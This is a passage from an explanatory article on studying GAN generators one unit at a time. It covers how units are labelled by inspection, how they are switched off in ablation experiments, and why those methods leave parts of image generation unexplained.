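# Studying GANs one unit at a time: what ablation and inspection showed, and what they could not reveal

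## What is a unit of a GAN, and how can it be studied?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together so that one learns to make images. That network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and outputs the probability that it is real, and is no longer needed after training. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. Over the following years, it became the dominant method for face generation, style transfer and several other image tasks, according to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026).

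Whatever rules a generator follows to draw a window or a tree are in its millions of learned weights. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for these rules in the generator's units, the components that make up each layer. They recorded where in the picture each unit was active, and they switched units off to see what disappeared.

### How a GAN learns

Training needs a collection of real images and no labels on them. In each round the generator G receives a batch of latent vectors, which are lists of random numbers z drawn from a simple distribution, and turns each one into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives these images along with real images x. For each it outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the image is real. Both networks then adjust their weights with respect to a single quantity:

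V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is an average, over real images in the first term and over latent vectors in the second. V is high when D outputs values near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. Training alternates between changing D's weights to raise V and changing G's weights to lower it. G affects only the second term, and it learns through D. The gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would change D's output, passes back through D into G. Goodfellow and colleagues compared G to counterfeiters and D to police. They also proved that if both networks had unlimited capacity, there would be a single optimum, where generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and D outputs 1/2 for every image. Actual GANs have limited capacity, so the proof does not guarantee this result for them.

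Only finished images enter V, so the formula does not reward a unit for representing trees or anything else a person could name. If a unit does match trees, the match arose either because it helped the generator make convincing images or by accident.

Three designs show how GANs developed in the years when this research began. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced Progressive GAN, which starts training on images of 4 by 4 pixels and adds layers until they reach 1024 by 1024. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, the largest GAN trained up to then, which makes images of a requested class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras,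 Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which feeds the random input into every layer instead of only the first.

Diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it step by step, have since taken the lead. *Vision-centric generative AI models* reports that they train more steadily, scale better, and soon surpassed GANs in quality and diversity. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, places GANs behind the frontier but still in industrial use where one-step generation or fine control through the latent vector matters more than following a text prompt. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) adds that GANs are also used for fast generation in a narrow domain from little training data. Their speed advantage has probably shrunk, since diffusion models now need far fewer steps than at first (*Image Generation Models*, 2026), and some developers combine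 GAN-style training with diffusion to generate images in one step. GANs remain convenient for studying units because each unit takes one set of values per image, whereas a diffusion model runs the same units again at every step.

### From random numbers to an image

A generator is a series of layers. Each layer takes the output of the previous layer and computes a new block of numbers. The sizes below are for the largest Progressive GAN generator, which makes 1024 by 1024 pixel images of faces.

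| Stage | Units | Grid | Numbers in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | – | – | 512 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 8,192 |
| Layers 3 and 4 | 512 | 8 × 8 | 32,768 |
| Layers 5 and 6 | 512 | 16 × 16 | 131,072 |
| Layers 7 and 8 | 512 | 32 × 32 | 524,288 |
| Layers 9 and 10 | 256 | 64 × 64 | 1,048,576 |
| Layers 11 and 12 | 128 | 128 × 128 | 2,097,152 |
| Layers 13 and 14 | 64 | 256 × 256 | 4,194,304 |
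| Layers 15 and 16 | 32 | 512 × 512 | 8,388,608 |
| Layers 17 and 18 | 16 | 1024 × 1024 | 16,777,216 |
| Image | 3 colours | 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 |

Layer 4, for example, outputs 512 grids of numbers, each 8 by 8. A unit is one of these grids considered as a component of the network, and its feature map is the grid's 64 values for a particular image. (Other authors call a unit a "channel", "neuron" or "feature".) The grid keeps the layout of the image. In a generator whose images measure 256 by 256 pixels, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but only roughly, because later layers let neighbouring cells affect one another. If unit 100 has large values in the bottom left corner of its feature map and values near zero elsewhere, it is active in the bottom left of the image.

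Each unit computes its map with its own filter, which takes a 3 by 3 window of cells from all 512 maps of the previous layer, multiplies those 4,608 numbers by learned weights and adds them up. The filter uses the same weights at every position. Negative results are then reduced to a fifth of their size. Progressive GAN also rescales the 512 values at each position by a common factor so that their average square is 1, which means a unit's final value also depends on the values of the other units at that position.

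A cut through the network at any one layer gives a compact notation. Write h for all the layers up to the cut, f for all the layers after it, and r for the block of numbers that passes between them:

r = h(z), x = f(r)

With the cut after layer 4, r is the 512 by 8 by 8 block. The second equation holds for Progressive GAN because z enters only at the first layer. In StyleGAN, a separate network converts z into a second vector w, which sets the scale and offset of every feature map in every layer. Each layer also receives fresh random noise, so the image depends on w and the noise as well as r.

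### Inspection and ablation

Inspection is a way to study a unit without changing it. A researcher generates many images, notes in which images and where the unit is active, and looks for what those places have in common. This shows what the unit's activity correlates with.

Ablation answers the question of what it brings about. The researcher forces one or more units to zero, leaves the latent vector and all other units of the layer as they were, runs the remaining layers and compares the two images. If U is the chosen set of units and the rest of r stays as it was, the comparison is between

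x = f(r_U, r_rest) and x_a = f(0, r_rest)

The reverse intervention, insertion, forces the units to a fixed high value at chosen positions to see whether an object appears.

Inspection and ablation can give different answers about what a unit does. Imagine a unit that is active wherever there are trees but only contributes the shade beneath them. Inspection would label it a tree unit, but ablating it would remove the shade and leave the trees in the image.

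### Where the methods came from

Both methods were developed on image classifiers, networks that score a picture against a fixed set of classes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took the nine strongest activations of a feature map and traced each one back through the layers to the pixels that caused it. The tracing showed that one map, whose patches seemed to have nothing in common, was responding to the grass in their backgrounds. They found edges and corners in the second layer and whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in the fifth. They also slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the class scores. When the square covered a dog's face, the top answer changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map of the fifth layer responded to lettering,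 but the classifier's score depended most on the wheel. Even in this early work, the strongest activity inside a network was a poor guide to what its output relied on.

Labelling units by eye is slow, and the labels are hard to compare across networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling in *Network Dissection* (2017). They collected images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 visual concepts appeared. For each unit of a classifier, they found the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. They then measured how much those positions overlapped with each concept, dividing the area common to both by the area covered by either. They named the unit after the concept with the most overlap if that overlap exceeded 4 per cent, which is a lenient threshold. To check the names, human raters looked at units from the last convolutional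 layer that people had already found interpretable. The raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 91 per cent of names written by other people.

### What is different about a generator

A unit in a classifier responds to an existing picture, so it makes sense to say that the unit detects something. In a generator, the units are active before the picture exists. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit that is active where lamp shades will appear in generated kitchens. The unit is part of the computation that draws the lamp shades, so it cannot be detecting them.

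A GAN's output is also harder to measure than a classifier's. The effect of ablating a unit in a classifier can be measured as a change in accuracy, a single number. A scene generator's output at 256 by 256 pixels is 196,608 colour values, and an ablation can alter many of them in ways that have no common scale. Generated images also come without object labels. *GAN Dissection* addressed both problems with a segmentation network, a separately trained network that assigns each pixel to an object class. The network could recognise 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. "The trees got smaller" could then be measured by counting tree pixels before and after the ablation. However, the count stays the same when the light changes or one style of door replaces another.

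A classifier discards most of the information in a picture, so one can ask whether a given layer still contains information about trees. That question isn't useful for Progressive GAN because x = f(r), which means r contains everything needed to produce the image, including any trees. The latent vector z does too, but its 512 random numbers don't explain the picture. Bau and colleagues instead asked how the information is arranged. They hoped to find that, for a given class of object, r splits into two parts, so that the object's appearance at a location depends mainly on a certain set of units there and hardly at all on the others. It was unclear whether a generator would be arranged so simply. The 32,768 numbers of layer 4 all derive from the same 512, so its feature maps cannot all vary independently, and an ablation can easily put the layer into a state that no latent vector would produce.

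### Four ways to fall short

The claim at issue is that inspecting and ablating every unit of a layer, one at a time, would still leave part of how the generator makes its images unexplained. This claim can mean four different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

Units may act jointly, in which case ablating them separately can be misleading. Suppose two units both have the value 1 and the area of a door in the image depends on them. If the area is their sum, ablating either removes half the door, and the separate effects add up to the whole. If it is their product, ablating either removes the entire door, and the separate effects add up to twice its area. If it is the larger of the two values, ablating either changes nothing, and a researcher who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither affects doors. Bau and colleagues allowed for joint effects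 from the start in *GAN Dissection*. They found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, and they searched for effective sets of units.

Or the gap may lie in the later layers. In the scene generators of *GAN Dissection*, ten more layers follow layer 4 before the final conversion to colours, and they can strengthen or suppress a signal depending on what surrounds it. This possibility is related to joint action, since units in one layer can combine their effects on the image only through later layers. But a researcher could find by experiment which units of layer 4 work together without learning where or how the later layers combine their effects. Bau and colleagues left open why their generator did not draw a door in the sky.

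More basically, a unit may be the wrong thing to study. The meaningful quantity might be a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units, and each unit might carry fragments of several directions. Bau and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a classifier in 2017. They mixed the 256 units of one layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information, and counted how many distinct concepts still matched a single channel. The number fell by 80 per cent. This is good evidence that units are better to study than random combinations, but well-chosen combinations could be better still.

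The fourth possibility is that understanding each piece does not explain the whole. Each object class has its own split of r into relevant and irrelevant units, so the sets for trees, doors and windows may overlap, and together they may not include every unit in the layer. A unit outside all of these sets may still affect the image's lighting or layout, for instance.

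## What do single units respond to?

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues inspected the units before switching any off. They compared every unit in a layer with every class the segmentation network could recognise, and named each unit after the class it matched best. The procedure follows *Network Dissection*, but uses the segmentation network's output instead of human annotations.

### How a unit gets its label

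Take one unit u of layer 4 and one class c, say trees. The first step is to enlarge the unit's 8 by 8 feature map for an image x to the size of the image, 256 by 256, by filling in values between neighbouring cells. Next comes a threshold t. Every pixel where the enlarged map r↑ exceeds t belongs to the unit's mask. The segmentation network supplies a second mask, s_c(x), which contains the pixels it assigns to trees. The intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two masks agree:

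IoU(u, c) = E|(r↑ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r↑ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure from *Network Dissection*, is the area two masks share (∧) divided by their combined area (∨). E averages each area over many latent vectors before the division. IoU ranges from 0 for masks with no pixels in common to 1 for identical masks.

The result depends heavily on t. A low threshold gives a mask that covers the trees and much else, while a high one may cover only the middle of a single tree. For each pair of unit and class, Bau and colleagues chose the t that maximises the information quality ratio I/H on a separate set of images. H is the joint entropy of the two masks, the average number of bits needed to state whether a pixel is in each mask. I is their mutual information, the number of bits saved because one mask partly predicts the other. It equals the sum of the two masks'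 individual entropies minus H.

As a small invented example, suppose an image has 10 by 10 pixels and trees cover 20 of them.

| Threshold t | Pixels in the unit's mask | Tree pixels among them | I/H | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.16 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 22 | 17 | 0.33 | 17/25 = 0.68 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.23 | 8/20 = 0.40 |

At t = 3, 17 pixels are in both masks, 5 only in the unit's mask, 3 only in the tree mask and 75 in neither. The entropies are 0.76 bits for the unit's mask, 0.72 for the tree mask and 1.11 for the two together, so I is 0.37 and I/H is 0.33. This is the highest of the three ratios, so t = 3 is the threshold and the unit's IoU for trees is 0.68. I/H could not replace the IoU as the final score, because it is also high for a unit that is active everywhere except on trees.

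Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class if the IoU was above 0.05 and the pixel accuracy was above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the masks agree, which was 0.92 in the example. Both thresholds are low enough for unrelated masks to pass. If two such masks each cover a tenth of the picture, they will overlap by chance on 1 per cent of it, giving an IoU of 0.053 and a pixel accuracy of 0.82. A label that barely meets the thresholds is therefore weak evidence about a unit, at least for classes that take up much of the picture.

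### What the labels showed

The best matches are far above that level. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit of layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images. If the two masks were equally large, each would share about half its area with the other. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and amount of clutter, so the unit was not matching one pattern of pixels. In total, 31 of the layer's 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas, and the example Bau and colleagues show has an IoU of 0.29.

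The labels depend on what the generator learned to draw. Bau, Zhu and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, a two-page summary of the work, count the classes that had at least one matching unit in layer 4 of four generators:

| Scene | Objects | Parts | Materials | Examples, with IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room | 12 | 27 | 4 | table 0.30, lower half of a person 0.21 |
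| Dining room | 10 | 29 | 2 | table 0.31, left half of a chandelier 0.21 |
| Kitchen | 6 | 34 | 2 | lower half of a cabinet 0.15, upper half of a stove 0.12 |
| Church exterior | 7 | 13 | 2 | tree 0.32, grass 0.25, dome 0.07 |

Parts outnumber whole objects in every row, but most of these "parts" exist because the researchers split the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated each half as a separate class. Some of these halves are parts in the ordinary sense, such as the top of a stove. Others, such as the left half of the ceiling, reflect where in the picture a unit is active more than what it represents.

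The labels also change with depth. Bau and colleagues labelled all 14 internal layers of the living-room generator. In the first layer, almost no units matched an object class, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, the units matched materials, edges and colours. Bau and colleagues later studied a kitchen generator, using a fixed threshold (the top 1 per cent of each unit's values) instead of the information-based one. Layer 5 had the most object and part classes, with 19 units specific to objects, 41 to parts, six to colours and one to a material. In the classifier from the same study, the last convolutional layer had the most object units. This difference makes sense, because a classifier ends with a decision about the scene, while a generator ends with pixels. Because the labels vary between layers,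 how interpretable a generator appears depends largely on which layer is chosen.

Changes to the training procedure also affected the units' labels. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN. In the second, the discriminator receives an added measure of how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect a generator that repeats itself. This raised the number of object, part and material classes with a matching unit by more than 40 per cent. The third version adds a step that rescales the values at each position, and the number of matching units rose by a further 19 per cent. Image quality improved along with these counts. During the training of a bedroom generator, the number of matching units, the number of classes they covered and their average IoU also grew. Three versions and one training run aren't enough to show whether units for objects improve the images,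 better image generation produces more such units, or the segmentation network works better on better pictures.

Distorted images can cause errors in the segmentation network's output, which lead to spurious unit labels. When Bau and colleagues labelled the units of WGAN-GP, an earlier design with more distorted output, the bedroom generator appeared to have units for sky, ground and buildings. Many of the spurious labels disappeared once the researchers left out the units that were most active in unrealistic images.

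### Checking the labels against people

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on people for one generator, a living-room model. They showed crowdworkers the images in which each of the 512 units in layer 4 was most active, with the active regions highlighted. Between five and nine workers described each unit in one or two words, giving 3,728 labels in total. For 201 units, at least half of the workers' labels were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

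The automatic method gave a confident label, with an IoU above 0.05, to 154 of those 201 units. The label matched the workers' word in 104 cases, and most of the others were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, other workers rated the labels, and most of them accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels (96 per cent) and all 201 human ones.

So the low IoU threshold did little harm on this model, at least for units that people could name. But the 96 per cent applies to only 154 of the 512 units. People did not agree on a word for 311 units, about three fifths of the layer, and the check did not assess any labels the method gave them. Agreement on a word is also a strict test of whether a unit means something, because workers who write "curve", "edge" and "rim" may well have seen the same thing.

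One unit was active mostly on sofas in its top 20 images, and people called it a sofa unit. The method labelled it "ceiling", and the raters rejected that label. But the raters had seen only the top 20 images, while the method had used over 1,000, and in that larger sample the unit marked ceilings more often than sofas. All five rejected labels arose in this way. It would be unfair to call them errors of the method, since it had more evidence than the raters. Neither label records that the unit marks both sofas and ceilings, which raises the question of whether units with several meanings are worth naming at all.

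The other unit was active on white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, like those that appear when a wide photograph is fitted into a square frame. People recognised the pattern immediately, but the method had no confident label for it because the segmentation network has no class for such bars. Missing classes also explain some of the other 46 units that people named consistently and the method did not. The segmentation network also makes errors on the classes it does have. Bau and colleagues report that the one they used in 2020 reached a mean IoU of only 23.4 per cent on objects.

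### Labels without a fixed list

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with free text. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images in which a unit is most active, masks everything except the active regions, and searches for a phrase d that fits those regions E. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the regions with this phrase. Maximising that alone would favour phrases that suit almost any unit, so a second model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit at all, and the score subtracts part of it:

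score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

Suppose the description "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.10 for units in general, while "splashes of water" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0001. "Objects" is twice as likely for these regions, but MILAN returns "splashes of water" because it scores higher, at −1.15 against −1.84.

To train the two models, Hernandez and colleagues collected about 60,000 descriptions, three for each of 20,000 units in seven networks. Two of the networks were BigGAN generators, with 8,736 units in total. The descriptions support the finding about layers and don't depend on a segmentation network. In the BigGAN trained on ImageNet, adjectives made up 7.8 per cent of the words people used to describe units in the first group of layers and 22.8 per cent in the last, which fits a progression from things to colours and textures.

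MILAN's descriptions also matched people's more closely than network dissection's labels did. The comparison used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four classifiers whose units MILAN had not seen in training, its descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against human ones, while network dissection's labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25. For BigGAN units, MILAN scored about 0.5 when it had trained on other units of the same generator, and 0.34 when it had trained only on classifiers. These scores are hard to read as accuracy, because people's descriptions of the same BigGAN unit scored only about 0.25 against one another. MILAN's mistakes included describing a BigGAN unit that people had called "sea life" as "similar color patterns", and a classifier unit that was active on musical instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes".

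Free text removes the limit that left the white bars without a name, but MILAN is limited by the descriptions it was trained on. According to *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such methods, the need for a specially collected dataset restricts MILAN's use elsewhere. Later captioning methods do slightly better on the same data. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average score of 0.382, against 0.362 for MILAN. These methods don't help with the sofa unit, because a description based on its 15 strongest images would probably be "sofas" again. Hernandez and colleagues call MILAN's descriptions partial and potentially noisy because each is based on a fixed number of images.

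Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, interpreted units without using labels. They reasoned that if a unit in a generator and a unit in a separately trained network are active in the same places, both probably correspond to something real in the images. They generated 1,600 images with a GAN, ran them through a second network and correlated every generator unit with every unit in the second network, across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. After repeating this for five image-recognition networks, including some trained without labels, they grouped the generator units that behaved alike. This typically produced about 50 groups per dataset. Some groups represented things a segmentation network might recognise, such as a head, a hand or a fish, and others represented contour, shading or skin tone.

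A match across networks gives better evidence than a single label does that a unit's pattern isn't an accident of one training run. A person still has to look at the images and decide what the pattern is. Matched units can also be wrong in the same way. In one image of a dog with its mouth closed, a StyleGAN unit and its partner were both active where the tongue would have been. The researchers also could not match two GANs directly, because it is hard to make them generate the same image, and the method failed on the diffusion models they tried.

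That last gap has since narrowed. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found matching units in image-recognition networks and diffusion models that generate an image in one step. As models get larger, the number of shared units grows roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units therefore has only about three to five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction shrinks. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend. The models studied were transformers, which are built differently from the generators in *GAN Dissection*, but the result suggests that labelling the units that have recognisable counterparts in other models will cover a smaller fraction of a model as models grow.

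### What the generator leaves out

All of these methods describe what a unit does in images the generator makes, so they provide no information about objects it never draws. Even if no unit is labeled for an object, the generator may still draw it using units that don't match any concept well. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked directly for objects the generator leaves out, in two ways.

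The first was to compare totals. They ran a segmentation network over 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and measured the area that each of 336 object classes covered. A single number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance, summarises the difference:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average areas of all classes in generated and real images, and Σ_g and Σ_t describe how the areas vary and which classes tend to occur together. Among bedroom generators, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance was well above sampling noise. A class-by-class comparison showed that a Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms drew too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

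Totals can't show what the generator does in place of a missing object. For that, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contained one and looked for the closest image the generator could make. Searching over latent vectors failed, because the search became stuck on poor solutions. They therefore searched over r, the block of numbers at an intermediate layer, and ran only the later layers f:

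r* = the r that minimises the difference between f(r) and the photograph x

The later layers alone can produce every image that the full generator can, because each of those images is f(r) for some r. They can also produce others, from values of r that no latent vector generates. So if the later layers can't produce the person in the photograph, the full generator can't either.

The argument works only if a reconstruction fails because no suitable r exists, not because the search missed it. Bau and colleagues tested this on images from the generator itself, for which a perfect answer exists, and recovered them with over 99 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence but not proof, because the search starts from an estimated latent vector and stays close to it, and a real photograph may have no good starting point nearby.

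When a photograph showed a large human figure in front of a church, the generator's reconstruction left the figure out entirely and continued the scene as if nobody had stood there. Fences disappeared in the same way. When the researchers gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, the reconstruction looked like a bed with a white sheet. Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions, since the generator left out people even though they are more common than fountains in the church photographs. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still cites the result as evidence that GANs omit whole classes of object instead of drawing them badly. Even a complete and correct list of unit labels would therefore describe only what the generator draws, and would not show how that differs from the photographs it learned from.

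### Correlation and cause

A high IoU is only a correlation, so a unit labeled "tree" could have one even if it contributed nothing but shade. When the dog's tongue was missing, a unit's activity did follow the tongue's surroundings without the tongue itself.

*Rosetta Neurons* also edited pictures through the matched units. It lowered the values of one or two maps, searched for a latent vector that produced those lower values, and generated a picture in which the beer was gone from the glass. The paper presents this as a counterfactual explanation of the units. But a new latent vector changes the other units as well, so the experiment shows only that the units' activity and the beer occur together, which the correlation had already established.

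Bau and colleagues found that unit 314 in their kitchen generator matched parts of windows. They could use the unit's peak activity alone to predict, with 78.2 per cent accuracy, whether an image would contain a large window. Yet the generator often drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, presumably using other units. They concluded that such correlations suggest but do not prove that a unit causes the object it matches, so they switched units off to test for causes.

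## What disappears when units are switched off?

In the second phase of *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked for the units that an object depends on. They ablated or inserted sets of units and used the segmentation network to measure how much of the object each image contained.

### The average causal effect

Both interventions can act on whole feature maps or only at chosen positions P. Ablating a set of units U gives the image x_a, as before, and inserting it gives

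x_i = f(k, r_rest)

The constant k depends on the class. For trees, it holds each unit's average value at the positions where the generator draws trees, weighted by how much of each position the trees cover. Setting all 512 units of layer 4 to k at one position will usually make a tree appear there, so the task is to find the few units that cause this.

The average causal effect (ACE) of the set U on class c is the difference between the two images:

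δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

E is an average over latent vectors and positions. The quantity s_c is the area of the class in the image, divided by its usual area so that rare and common classes can be compared. Suppose trees usually cover 20 per cent of a church picture, insertion raises this to 50 per cent and ablation lowers it to 8 per cent. The ACE would be (50 − 8)/20 = 2.1.

Most of that 2.1 comes from insertion. A set of units can therefore have a high ACE because it is good at adding trees, even if many trees survive its ablation. For the removal experiments, Bau and colleagues reported a simpler figure, the share of the object's pixels that disappears:

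share removed = 1 − E[s_c(x_a)] / E[s_c(x)]

In the example this is 60 per cent.

### Searching for a set of units

A single unit also has an ACE, but objects tend to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues had to search for sets of units. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test one by one.

They replaced the choice of a set with a weight α for each unit, between 0 and 1, that controls how strongly the intervention changes it. All the units change at once:

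x′_a = f((1 − α)·r, other positions)

x′_i = f(α·k + (1 − α)·r, other positions)

If a unit has a value of 3, a k of 8 and a weight of 0.25, its value becomes 2.25 in the first image and 4.25 in the second. With a weight of 1, the values would be 0 and 8, as in a full ablation and a full insertion.

The search looks for the weights that minimise

−δ(α→c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term falls as the ACE rises. The second is an L2 penalty, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, scaled by λ. Only this penalty discourages large weights on units that have little effect.

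Since the weights vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 of them together. The unit with the highest IoU for the class starts with a weight of 1, and the others start with weights in proportion to their IoU. Each step uses a new sample of latent vectors and positions, and resets any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1. Half of the sampled positions already contain the object, and the other half would gain it if all the units were set to k. Random positions would mostly be unhelpful for a class such as doors, because most of a church picture is sky, grass and trees, where doors don't appear. After the optimization, Bau and colleagues ranked the units by weight and kept the top 20, using the same number for every class and generator to make the comparisons fair.

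GAN Dissection adds an L2 penalty to find a minimal set of units, but an L2 penalty isn't well suited to that. Suppose 40 units have interchangeable effects and a total weight of 20 is enough to remove an object. The penalty is √20, or about 4.5, if 20 units get full weight, but only √10, or about 3.2, if all 40 get half weight. Minimizing the penalty therefore spreads the weight, and keeping only the top 20 units then discards half of those that matter. This makes little difference for an object that depends on a few strong units, but it could leave much of an object in place if that object depends on many weak ones.

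Even so, when Bau and colleagues ablated larger and larger sets of tree units in a church generator, the sets chosen by the search's weights removed more trees than those chosen by IoU. The buildings remained, and they switched off the same units in every image. So the units that overlap best with trees aren't quite the ones that do most to produce them. The comparison doesn't show whether some high-IoU units have little effect of their own or duplicate the effect of units already in the set.

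### Trees, and the walls behind them

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues went back to the simpler ranking by IoU. They took the 20 units of layer 4 that best matched trees in a church generator, set them to zero and measured the result over 10,000 images. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent. Trees were fewer and smaller. Other objects stayed the same, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

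Switching off those 20 units, just 4 per cent of the layer, removed slightly more than half of the tree pixels, which is good evidence that the units help to produce trees. Some of the remaining tree pixels may have survived because of how the units were ranked, since the earlier search had found more effective sets. The rest must depend on units outside the 20.

The same study also removed units from a scene classifier. Removing the 20 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts lowered the accuracy on that class from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left the accuracy at 77.7 per cent. The 20 units were therefore close to being both necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The tree experiment tests only whether the units are necessary, and finds that about half of the tree area depends on them. Accuracy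 and area are different scales, so the comparison doesn't prove that generators spread their computation over more units than classifiers do. But the classifier result is much clearer because researchers tested both removing the chosen units and keeping only those units.

Where trees disappeared, the generator drew the walls and windows they had been hiding. Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator appears to compute more detail than the final picture needs. They took this as a strong sign that it has learned a structured model of the scene, not just a summary of visible pixel patterns.

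The wall in the ablated image has to come from what remains of r, and it could do so in two ways. Other units at the tree's positions may already have encoded a wall behind the tree, which is the interpretation Bau and colleagues favour. Or the later layers may have continued the wall from neighbouring positions, in which case there was no hidden wall before the ablation. Setting all 512 units to zero at the tree's positions would help distinguish these explanations, because a wall that still appeared there would have to come from the surrounding positions.

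### Objects that stay

Some furniture was harder to remove than trees. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found 20 units each for people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs in a conference-room generator, then ablated each set in 1,000 random images. This removed most of the pixels belonging to people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared completely. In *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short account of the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues wrote that "not every object has a simple causal encoding".

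They then tested one object, windows, across different scenes. For each of five generators, trained separately on conference rooms, churches, living rooms, kitchens and bedrooms, they found 20 units for windows and ablated them. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms and harder to remove from the other scenes. In bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. How easily windows can be removed therefore depends on the generator and what it learned, not just on windows being flat, rectangular or simple to draw.

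In some scenes the windows only became smaller or fewer, and in others something similar, such as a painting, replaced them. The share of pixels removed measures how much of a class is gone, but not what replaced it. A window that turns into a painting therefore counts as fully removed if the segmentation network labels the painting correctly, even though there is still a framed rectangle on the wall.

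### Does the scene need them, or do other units carry them?

Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the type of scene almost requires it. Chairs define a conference room, so they can't be removed, while people are optional. Modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, and the generator seems to have learned this pattern.

They offered this as a hypothesis, and it fits the results. However, they proposed it after seeing which objects survived, and they had no independent measure of how much choice a scene allows. One such measure would be the share of training photographs that contain the object. This share could differ from what building codes suggest, since a photograph of a room with a window may not show the window. With this share for a few dozen classes, one could check whether common objects are harder to remove.

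The hypothesis also doesn't explain how the chairs survive. The discriminator is used only during training, so nothing checks whether an ablated conference room still has chairs. If they survive because the scene requires them, it must be through something the network learned in training. Layer 4 may have many units that produce chairs, so that removing 20 isn't enough, or later layers may restore the chairs based on the rest of the room.

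The labels partly support the idea that other units carry the object. A set of 20 units can't include all 65 sofa units in the living-room generator. Bau and colleagues found more units for windows than for any other whole object in the bedroom generator, while windows ranked only seventh in the conference-room generator. This agrees with how hard the windows were to remove. But the conference-room generator had more units for people than for tables, and it was the people who disappeared, so counting labelled units is not enough to predict which objects will survive.

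Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences*, measured causal effects instead. They also used a Progressive GAN trained on conference rooms, and calculated the ACE of each unit on each type of object. For chairs the effects were spread evenly over many units. For paintings and lights they were concentrated in a few. The researchers then ablated the 20 units with the highest ACE for each object:

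| Object | Spread of effects over units | After ablating the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling lights | Concentrated | The lights disappeared |
| Paintings | Concentrated | The paintings disappeared, and doors and windows emerged |
| Chairs | Flat | The chairs remained, slightly smaller |

Switching off a fixed number of units should remove less of an object when more units contribute to it. If effects simply added up and the units behind each object contributed equally, switching off 20 of 100 chair units would remove a fifth of the chairs, while switching off 20 of 25 painting units would remove four fifths of the paintings.

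Liu and colleagues also found that Progressive GAN's rescaling of the values at each position works against ablation. If a_j is the value of unit j and the layer has M units, the rescaled value is

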